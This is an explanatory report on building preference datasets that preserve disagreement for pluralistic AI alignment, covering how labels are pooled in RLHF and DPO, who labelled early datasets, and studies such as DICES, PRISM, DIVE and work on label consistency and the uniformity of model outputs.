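# Malleable and pluralistic datasets for aligning AI models to diverse values

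## What is a dataset that can be adapted to different values?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a record of which response someone preferred. AI developers use these datasets to teach language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how blunt to be, when to refuse, and what to advise a person facing a hard choice. People in different communities judge such things differently. If a dataset contains only one group's judgements, or an average of everyone's, a model trained on it learns a single standard, even though people all over the world use it. Pluralistic alignment is the field that tries to train and test models to represent differing human values instead of averaging them. Part of that work is building datasets that preserve disagreement, or that a developer can adapt to another community without starting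 again.

### How preferences become training data

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 before any fine-tuning. When given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders and an international convention on plant varieties.

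Developers call everything they do after pretraining "post-training". *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual order. The model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from comparisons between answers (preference tuning), and then undergoes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests. Values can enter at any stage, but people's comparative judgements enter at preference tuning, because no program can check whether advice was kind or a joke was in bad taste. Preference tuning had most of the field's attention in early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and is now one stage among several. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, still relies on learned human preferences for open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists.

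In an invented example, a user writes: "My mother is 82 and can't live alone any more. Should she move in with us?" A developer gathers many such prompts and has language models write candidate responses. Response A advises the family to take her in, because children owe their parents care. Response B recommends a good care home, so that mother and children both keep their independence. Labellers, often paid workers, pick one of the two. Their picks don't only reflect their own values, because a project manager or a client often decides which values the labels should put first, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. The chosen response is also not necessarily right, since it was only compared with one other.

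Developers then often simplify these records. In one early project at Anthropic, as Lambert describes it, labellers marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one response, and the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. Where several people judge the same pair, developers commonly merge their judgements into one label, for instance by majority vote. Suppose 100 people compared the two answers about the mother and 70 preferred A. After a majority vote, the dataset would record only "A chosen, B rejected", the same label it would record if 51 or 99 had preferred A.

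There are two common ways to train on such pairs. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a reward model: usually a language model with a small added component that outputs a single number, a score for the response. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the dataset. The developer then has the language model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring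 responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The formula can represent some disagreement. If the dataset kept all 100 votes on the mother's case, the best-fitting lead for A would be about 0.85, which the formula converts back to 70%. If it kept only the majority label, nothing in that example would stop the lead from growing. But even with all the votes, each response ends up with a single number, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards the response with the higher number. The 30 people who preferred B only narrow A's lead. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying assumption that a model should fit the "average" human preference and treat the variation around it as noise.

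*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly and keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each pair, it raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the frozen copy, and it makes the largest corrections where the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Mathematically, DPO has the same goal as the older method, but the reward is implicit in the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Lambert notes that in practice the likelihood of both responses can fall, with the rejected one falling further. He also notes that standard DPO weights every pair equally, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a 99–1 split.

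*Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites figures showing that labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. This suggests that most of the rest arose because people wanted different things from an answer.

### What a model could do with disagreement

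Keeping the disagreement helps only if a developer knows what the model should do with it. Sorensen and colleagues define three possibilities, which would lead a model to answer the question about the mother very differently.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable views in one reply. It would set out the case for taking the mother in, for a care home, and perhaps for paid help in her own house. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public will accept at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They are thinking of requests for advice, where a single confident answer can sway someone who would do better to deliberate. The difficulty is that someone has to decide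 which views are reasonable, and careless choices produce false balance, in which a fringe view is presented as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support each view has, but they add that the language models of 2024 did this badly.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully reflects a stated perspective, group or set of values when asked to. If a user asks for advice based on Confucian filial duty, the model reasons from filial duty to a recommendation. If the user says that her family puts each member's independence first, it reasons from that. This suits anyone who wants to customise a model, but it doesn't settle which perspectives a developer should allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to stereotype. A model can also change its answer on request without representing the perspective accurately,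 so testers need evidence from people who hold that perspective.

Under distributional pluralism, the model should give each answer as often as a specified population does. If 70% of that population would take the mother in and 30% would choose a care home, the model should recommend taking her in on about 700 of 1,000 separate runs. A researcher piloting a survey might want this, but a worried daughter probably doesn't, because she sees only one run. If a harmful opinion is common in the population, it will also be common in the output. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected the frequencies that the model is supposed to match.

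One model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. For example, a model that sets out every reasonable view in each reply always includes a minority opinion, while a distributional model expresses it only as often as the minority does. So a buyer or regulator can infer rather little about what a model will do from the word "pluralistic" alone.

It also leaves out whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work published up to October 2026, separates two questions that earlier papers often treated as one: what the model should do with disagreement, and whose judgements define success. The people whose judgements define success, called the reference population, might be a whole population taken together, the people of one country or region, or a subgroup such as women over 60.

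The choice of reference population matters because a model can match a population overall while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two hypothetical groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the combined figure of 50%. Narrower reference populations expose such errors, but each division leaves fewer people in each group, and when the groups are small enough, the differences between them may be due to chance.

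Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 specified an aim and a reference population clearly enough to classify. Some covered more than one combination of the two, so there were 38 classifications in all. Of these, 18 were for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism, and four for Overton pluralism. All four Overton cases considered a population as a whole. They found no eligible study of whether a model covers the range of views *within* a particular country or subgroup, a gap that matters to anyone who wants to serve a community without ignoring the differences within it.

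### What makes a dataset malleable

This report uses "malleable dataset", which is not a settled technical term, to mean a dataset whose labels a developer can reweight, rewrite or regenerate for another community without starting again. Malleability is a property of the data and pluralism is a property of the model, and neither guarantees the other. A developer could fit a highly malleable dataset to a single community and train a model that reflects only that community's majority, but could later adapt the same dataset to different values. Reweighting, rewriting and regenerating differ mainly in how much of the original example they keep.

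Reweighting changes the dataset the least. It requires disaggregated data, which keeps each labeller's own judgement with an identifier or background details. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for example, links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a profile of the person who gave it. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people who judged the mother's case live in villages and 40 in cities, and that 54 of the villagers but only 16 of the city dwellers preferred A. For a community where 90% of people live in cities, the developer multiplies each group's support for A by its share of that community and adds the results (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40%). Support for A is then 45%, so B becomes the chosen response.

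The calculation required no relabelling, but it assumes that those 40 city dwellers judge much as the new community's would. Weighting also cannot represent a group that had no labellers, or add an option that neither response offered, such as paid help at home. Still, the first requirement is only that the developer publish the individual scores it already holds. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the mean of five people's scores. A later release added the individual ones, and Xu and colleagues want other datasets to do the same.

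Relabelling keeps the prompt and the responses but replaces the judgements. It works where labels follow a written rule. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024), for example, stores a safety config beside each prompt and its chosen and rejected responses. The config is a written description of what content is allowed and disallowed in one setting. In the mother's case, an advice service might start from the rule "encourage families to care for older relatives at home", which makes A the chosen response. A service elsewhere might replace that rule with "do not presume that relatives will provide care; treat professional care as a normal choice". A person, or a judge model (a language model that labels in a person's place), then compares the same two responses under the new rule and picks B. Replacing the rule is quick, but the usefulness of the new labels depends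 on whether the rule states what the community wants and whether the person or model applies it as the community's members would.

Regenerating a dataset replaces both the responses and the labels. The developer has a language model turn a population's survey answers into training examples. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) does this with an international survey of values. Suppose a survey asks whether adult children have a duty to look after their parents, and a respondent agrees strongly. The language model writes the question about the mother, with A as the preferred response and B as the other. For a second country, the developer repeats the process with that country's answers, and the new examples may favour B, or concern a widowed father and a hospital bill. Only the survey answers come from people. The language model writes the conversation and infers which chatbot reply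 someone who gave that survey answer would prefer.

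## Who should label the data, and do labels show what people value?

Reweighting, relabelling and regenerating all start from somebody's judgements. For the first widely used chatbots, those judgements came from small groups of contractors.

### Who has done the labelling so far

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early "HH" (helpful and harmless) dataset. About 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from the freelance marketplace Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. Anthropic paid them by the task, which rewarded quick conversations. A second pool of Mechanical Turk workers contributed less regularly, mostly by red teaming,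 or trying to provoke a model into harmful answers.

A related Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), covers 324 US-based red-teamers, about 50 of whom produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Only 115 of the 324 filled in the demographic survey, so 115 is the number of survey respondents, not of HH labellers. About two-thirds of the respondents had a college degree, twice the share in the US population.

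OpenAI hired a similar number of contractors, about 40, to label data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It used a test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Even after this screening, labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

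Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, used ten fixed questions to review the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). Three-quarters of the InstructGPT labellers were under 35, about nine in ten had a university degree, and roughly half lived in Southeast Asia. The HH labellers all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. The two pools differed substantially from each other and from the worldwide public that now uses chatbots.

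OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their labellers different instructions. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The same person could therefore give different labels in the two projects, or at the two stages of OpenAI's project, even if her values stayed the same.

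Outsiders can find out less about whose judgements shaped a 2025 model than a 2022 one. Chalkidis found detailed accounts only in the early GPT, Claude and Llama papers, and little or nothing in later ones. In more recent documents, for example, Anthropic says that data-work platforms engage and manage the workers, but not who those workers are. Commercial secrecy is one possible reason. Another is that developers now generate much of their training data with models.

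### What one score does to two groups

Small, unrepresentative pools would matter less if training preserved the differences inside them. It usually doesn't, as a variation on the question about the 82-year-old mother shows. Suppose 60% of labellers belong to a group that prefers response A (take her in) with probability 0.9, and 40% belong to a group that prefers A with probability 0.1. The overall rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around converts a probability p into a lead for A of ln(p / (1 − p)):

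| | Share of labellers | Probability of preferring A | Lead for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 0.90 | +2.2 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| Everyone pooled | 100% | 0.58 | +0.32 |

A lead of 0.32 means a slight preference for A, which nobody in the example has. The pooled reward understates how strongly group 1 prefers A and wrongly implies that group 2 prefers A too. A model trained on it would favour A for everyone.

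Changing who is recruited can reverse the result, even if no labeller changes their view. If group 1 made up 40% of the pool and group 2 60%, the pooled rate would be 0.42 and the lead −0.32, so the model would learn to recommend the care home.

Pooling can also happen without a majority vote. Xu and colleagues point out that some major public preference datasets have only one labeller for each item. Similar prompts then go to different people, and the reward model averages over their answers during training. Without labeller identifiers, a 58 to 42 split looks the same whether it comes from two opposed camps or from 100 people who could each go either way.

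### Three datasets that keep each person's judgement

Three projects recruited people from varied backgrounds and kept their individual answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety judgements of chatbot conversations. PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, covers conversations that the participants held themselves and links their ratings to personal profiles. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, which records how harmful people found AI-generated images.

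| Dataset | What people judged | Who judged | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, smaller set | 350 conversations | 104 people in the US, after quality checks | 104 |
| DICES, larger set | 990 conversations | 173 people in the US and India, before quality checks | 60–70 |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Usually one |
| DIVE | 1,000 prompts with their images | 637 people in 30 demographic groups | About 32 on average |

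DICES has the most judgements for each item. Its conversations come from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the smaller set, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of labellers in 12 groups (three age bands by four racial or ethnic categories), and every labeller judged every conversation. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made their verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

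The crowd's majority verdict differed from an in-house safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The majority verdict can be "safe" even when 40% of the people object, so the crowd may be less lenient than these figures suggest. Because DICES includes the individual verdicts, a developer can find the conversations that drew many objections and decide how many should count.

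A harder problem is that quality control may remove sincere disagreement along with careless work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the original 123 labellers, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. A bored worker might use one label throughout, but so might someone with an unusually high tolerance for offensive talk. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work. Coverage is also narrow, with 1,340 conversations across the two sets, two countries, and a handful of demographic categories.

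For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues divided people more finely, into 30 groups combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each group. They favoured images that reviewers trained in safety policy had disagreed about. Each labeller rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

The average differences between broad groups were small. For harm to themselves, the probability that a Black labeller would give a higher score than a White labeller was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. For the youngest group compared with the oldest, it was 0.503, a difference that is statistically detectable but of almost no practical use. A person's group therefore only weakly predicts how that person will judge a given image.

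Differences between groups were clearer when Rastogi and colleagues combined traits. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means people agree more with their own group. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole (ages 18 to 27) and 1.39 for its Black members. To see how this could affect a safety review, they simulated five-person panels from one ethnic group and compared them with five-person panels from everyone else. South Asian, Latino and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 images for bias that the comparison panels passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. The share is probably lower among ordinary images, since the researchers chose these partly because people disagreed about them.

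The trained reviewers and two automatic safety classifiers also missed many of the biased images that DIVE's labellers considered harmful. In DICES, by contrast, the expert was stricter than the crowd. The two studies used different material and combined votes differently. DIVE took the higher of each person's two harm scores, then the most common result across people. Neither study supports a general rule about whether experts or crowds are more cautious. DIVE has no background information on the trained reviewers, so either their training or their demographics could explain the gap between them and the labellers.

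Each image in DIVE has about 32 ratings spread over 30 groups, so usually only one member of each group has judged it. The ratings can therefore show a group's tendencies across many images, but they can't establish what one group, such as Latina women over 44, thinks of a particular image.

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, sometimes after being told to raise something controversial or important to them, and rated up to four models' replies on a slider from 1 to 100. The prompts show what people want to discuss with a chatbot, but two people seldom rate the same exchange. Kirk and colleagues did find some overlapping prompts, including a cluster from seven religious and seven non-religious people asking whether God exists, and they report that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

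They also used PRISM to simulate what happens when a panel picks one model for everybody. Smaller panels more often chose a model that the wider population liked less, and panels drawn from one group tended to serve people outside that group worse. In the United States, panels of 100 White people appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, yet they left non-White people worse off, so a better average can hide a worse result for some groups. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the best-liked model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite when shown with three others.

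PRISM includes samples matched to the UK and US censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, and smaller samples from many other countries. All participants speak English and do paid online work, and the whole sample still leans White, Western and educated. So although the participants were born in 75 countries, they do not represent those countries' populations well.

### More people, or more labels for each item?

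The three designs distribute their labels differently. The total number of labels equals the number of items times the labels per item, or the number of people times the labels each person gives. The smaller DICES set has 36,400 usable verdicts (350 conversations × 104 people). With five people per conversation, the same number of verdicts would have covered 7,280 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues put ordinary practice at three to five people per item.

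Small panels are unreliable on divided questions. If 58% of a population prefers A, the estimate from five random people has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The error falls to 9 points with 32 people and 5 points with 104. In the example of the two groups, a majority of five random labellers would choose B about 35% of the time. A community that makes up a tenth of the pool would have no members on 59% of such panels.

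Those figures support collecting more labels per item for a test set, where a developer needs to know how people divide on each item. But a reward model learns from patterns across many items, so its training can benefit from a single label on each of a large number of them. Who provides the extra labels also matters. If the 104 people in DICES judged another 350 conversations, the dataset would cover more situations but still represent the same 104 people. Aroyo and colleagues left open the ideal number of labellers per conversation.

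A language model can stretch the budget by guessing the labels that nobody buys. It guesses some people's preferences worse than others', so the developer has to decide whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as a problem of dividing a scarce good. Each person gets a score U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A bought label counts as having no error. The method, which they call Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), repeatedly asks the question with the highest estimated value:

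value of a question ≈ (expected error / M) × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

M is the number of comparisons per person. The weight w lets the developer favour a chosen group, such as the students a tutoring app is meant for. The setting ρ controls how much the method favours people the data currently represents badly. At ρ = 1, how well the data represents someone makes no difference. At ρ = −5, a question put to someone with a score of 0.77 is worth about 1.6 times as much as an otherwise identical question put to someone with a score of 0.87.

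The expected error is hard to estimate because nobody knows the person's answer before asking. Ding and colleagues use predictions from three other language models in place of that answer. Suppose the first model gives a 90% chance that a person prefers A. If the other models also average 90%, the expected squared error is 0.09. If they average 30%, it rises to 0.57, and the question becomes much more worth asking.

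WAPA was tested on simulated people from several world regions, with labels bought for 20% of the comparisons. In the African collection, the average score was 82 out of 100 with no bought labels, 86 with random purchases, and 90 with WAPA. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight on a chosen tenth of the people raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points, but the group used over a third of the budget and the average for everyone fell. Lowering ρ to −5 then restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-represented tenth.

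These choices made little difference after training. Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of settings in two collections, and the trained models' scores for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points, whereas WAPA beat random purchases by at least 0.37. For the trained model, then, finding the badly guessed labels mattered more than the exact priority given to one group. The experiments are also limited evidence about real labelling projects, because the "purchases" revealed existing labels, which were synthetic in the collections used for training.

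### Does a label record a value?

WAPA's accounting assumes that a person's label is correct. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They argue that researchers have debated how to combine labellers' preferences without first checking that those preferences exist.

One argument for doubting that labels show what people value comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other studies found that people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so "90% survive" and "10% die" lead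 to different choices. Two labellers may also have firm preferences but mean different things by "helpful", with one wanting information and the other comfort.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in PRISM, where some people had rated exactly the same prompt and response more than once. They took the 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 and sorted them into four kinds:

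| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
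| Measurement artefact: the task or the person's attention failed | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a moral judgement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, using pluralistic methods |

Of these cases, 57% were non-attitudes, but the cases were all selected for being inconsistent, so this does not mean that 57% of all labels are meaningless. The non-attitudes concerned generic content such as greetings. The classification itself depends partly on content, because an unstable rating counts as a non-attitude if the prompt gives no plausible basis for a preference. On questions about values, most of the unstable ratings were constructed preferences, which can still carry some information about what a person values. The inconsistency could also have arisen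 because PRISM showed several replies together, so the same greeting might get a different score depending on the replies beside it.

The same person sometimes gives very similar items different scores. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs, although the researchers used a looser standard of similarity. Among the PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 71% had scores within 15 points of each other and 17% had scores more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

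Ghafouri and colleagues propose building four checks into new datasets. A developer can repeat an item on another occasion, reword it, change the order of the responses, or ask several questions about the same value. Genuine preferences should mostly stay the same across all four. None of the checks would catch a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person answers consistently. Finding such differences in interpretation takes interviews or statistical comparisons of how groups respond to the same items.

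Labelling errors don't always cancel out in a large dataset. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, removing inconsistent labellers as quality control would have raised the dataset's harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that demographics, ideology and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular type of person.

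Empty answers also distort the example of the two groups. If 30% of group 1's labels are coin flips, its observed support for A falls from 90% to 78% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), and its fitted lead drops from 2.2 to about 1.3. A group with firm views and some careless answers then looks the same as a group with milder views, even in a dataset that keeps every identifier.

### What changes when labellers think for longer

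If people construct some preferences while they label, the time and tools they have should affect what they say. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this in a very small study in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*. Their system presents possible answers to a question as branches of a tree. Each fork is a decision about what the question means, what to assume or what to value. Users can go back, choose differently and see which answers follow.

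Five computer science graduate students each picked a contested request to a chatbot. They spent about ten minutes ranking four ready-made answers, then described the ideal answer and the considerations that should guide it. Next they spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised their descriptions.

All five students changed something. One had picked a question about why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries. This student first wanted the model to lead with the harm done by the beauty standard, but later preferred an answer that gave the historical and commercial background and asked what the user wanted to explore. The student's list of governing considerations stayed the same. Another student, whose request promoted cow urine as a cancer treatment, kept the ideal answer but added three considerations, including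 deferring to a medical professional. A third, whose request was to polish an essay praising colonisation, considered an exception for class exercises but rejected it because people would use it as a workaround. This student kept the refusal and added a reason for it.

A label would have missed much of this. The first student changed their preferred answer without changing the considerations they stated, and the second gave different reasons for the same answer. Kirk and colleagues report a similar problem on a larger scale in PRISM, where what participants said in advance they wanted from a model was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.

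The study can't show that the tree caused the changes. Ranking always came first and took less than a third of the time, so 35 more minutes with a pen and paper might have changed people's answers as much. The later answers were more considered but not necessarily truer, and a developer still has to decide whether a dataset should record people's first reactions or their considered views.

### Disagreement between people and within one person

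Xu and colleagues argue that datasets should preserve "human label variation", meaning legitimate differences between labellers rather than errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. Researchers once treated all such variation as noise, and later as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues argue that preserving it should also be a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because the differences reflect the plurality of values that alignment is supposed to respect.

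Their practical advice resembles survey methodology. A developer should define the target population, set recruitment quotas for its groups, and correct remaining imbalances by weighting. Ratings and written explanations should supplement pairwise choices, which make people pick a winner even when they have no preference. An institution that must reach one decision can still record the disagreement, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions with their rulings.

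This does not fully answer Ghafouri and colleagues. Xu and colleagues are mainly concerned with differences between people, whereas the strongest evidence in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* concerns people who contradict themselves. Both can occur in one dataset, so it is useful to compare their rates. If a labeller departs from her own earlier scores as often as she departs from another labeller's, we can learn little about their values from their disagreement. If both labellers are consistent but disagree with each other, averaging their scores destroys real information.

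There is some evidence that labels contain real information. In DIVE, people in several demographic groups agreed more with their own group than with outsiders, which would not happen if they had answered at random. In PluriHarms, most people gave similar scores to equivalent prompts. But a group pattern doesn't show whether any one person's label is reliable. Checking that requires people to rate some items more than once, which uses part of the labelling budget. Repeating five of the 50 or so images that each DIVE labeller saw would have taken 3,185 ratings, about a tenth of the total.

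## Which answers should labellers choose between?

Even careful, consistent labellers from every part of society can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws comfort from their faith, while others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If every candidate response is secular, a religious labeller picks the secular one she likes most, and the dataset records nothing about her wish for a religious one, so reweighting can't recover that preference.

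### What people chose and what models wrote

To find out whether this happens with everyday requests, Zhang and colleagues described the values in replies using two dimensions. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, by applying factor analysis to answers about God, abortion, homosexuality, national pride and similar subjects. Factor analysis looks for a few patterns that underlie many answers.

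The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People with traditional values put more weight on religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. People with secular-rational values put less weight on these and more on reason and individual choice. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values put more weight on economic and physical security, and tend to have low trust and to be wary of outsiders. People with self-expression values favour environmental protection, equality for women and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in political and economic decisions. In the case of the 82-year-old mother, the more traditional answer is to take her in because children owe their parents care.

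The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?", and showed each participant 20 of them, each with four replies. The researchers picked three of the replies by hand from a model's output, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced reply. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

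A traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. The second dimension used the same scale, from survival at 0 to self-expression at 1. Participants' average scores varied widely within each of the five countries, but the countries' distributions were similar, perhaps because the prompts were not political. For requests like these, a developer who built one version of a chatbot per country would miss most of the variation.

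Next, 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each, and a judge model based on GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% had chosen replies that were, on at least one dimension, more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's average.

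The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. Asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote in English about civic engagement and inclusivity, and in Hindi about free access, accuracy and saving time.

The 41% figure excludes the times participants chose Llama's default reply, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues left those choices out because the default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave that side two of the four replies. With the defaults included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, although many still fall in the survival half. The survey doesn't show whether people liked the default's values or just its writing.

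The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and, at the average rate, chose the default on eight or nine, leaving five or six choices to split between two averages. Someone choosing at random would often score far from 0.5, so chance may explain some of the spread among participants and some of the 59%. The models' scores average over many more answers, so their lean is more certain than the exact size of the gap. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may lean differently.

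### Why a higher temperature does not help

Developers usually get several different replies out of one model by sampling at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

At a temperature T of 1, the model samples tokens using its own probabilities. A lower T makes the likeliest tokens even more likely, and a higher T makes the probabilities more equal. But the formula doesn't distinguish tokens that would change the values in a reply from tokens that would only change its wording. As T rises, "Healing takes time" can become "recovery takes a while" long before it becomes a prayer. At very high temperatures, the text stops making sense.

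Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the replies for settings between 0 and 1. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) tested temperatures up to 2.0 on questions about emotional norms in Chile, Mexico and the United States. The models' scores hardly changed, and at the highest settings the output became so wordy that scores were missing. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the similarity of replies to what the model has learned rather than to the sampling method. Its experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to, because every alternative sampling method it tested was more restrictive than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.

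Different models may give much the same answers, so mixing models may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how similar the replies were using embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. In 79% of cases, a single model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

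Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much those numbers show. Two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ, as when one metaphor describes time as a river and another describes it as a thief. Pairs like this typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that answers cluster, and in their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river.

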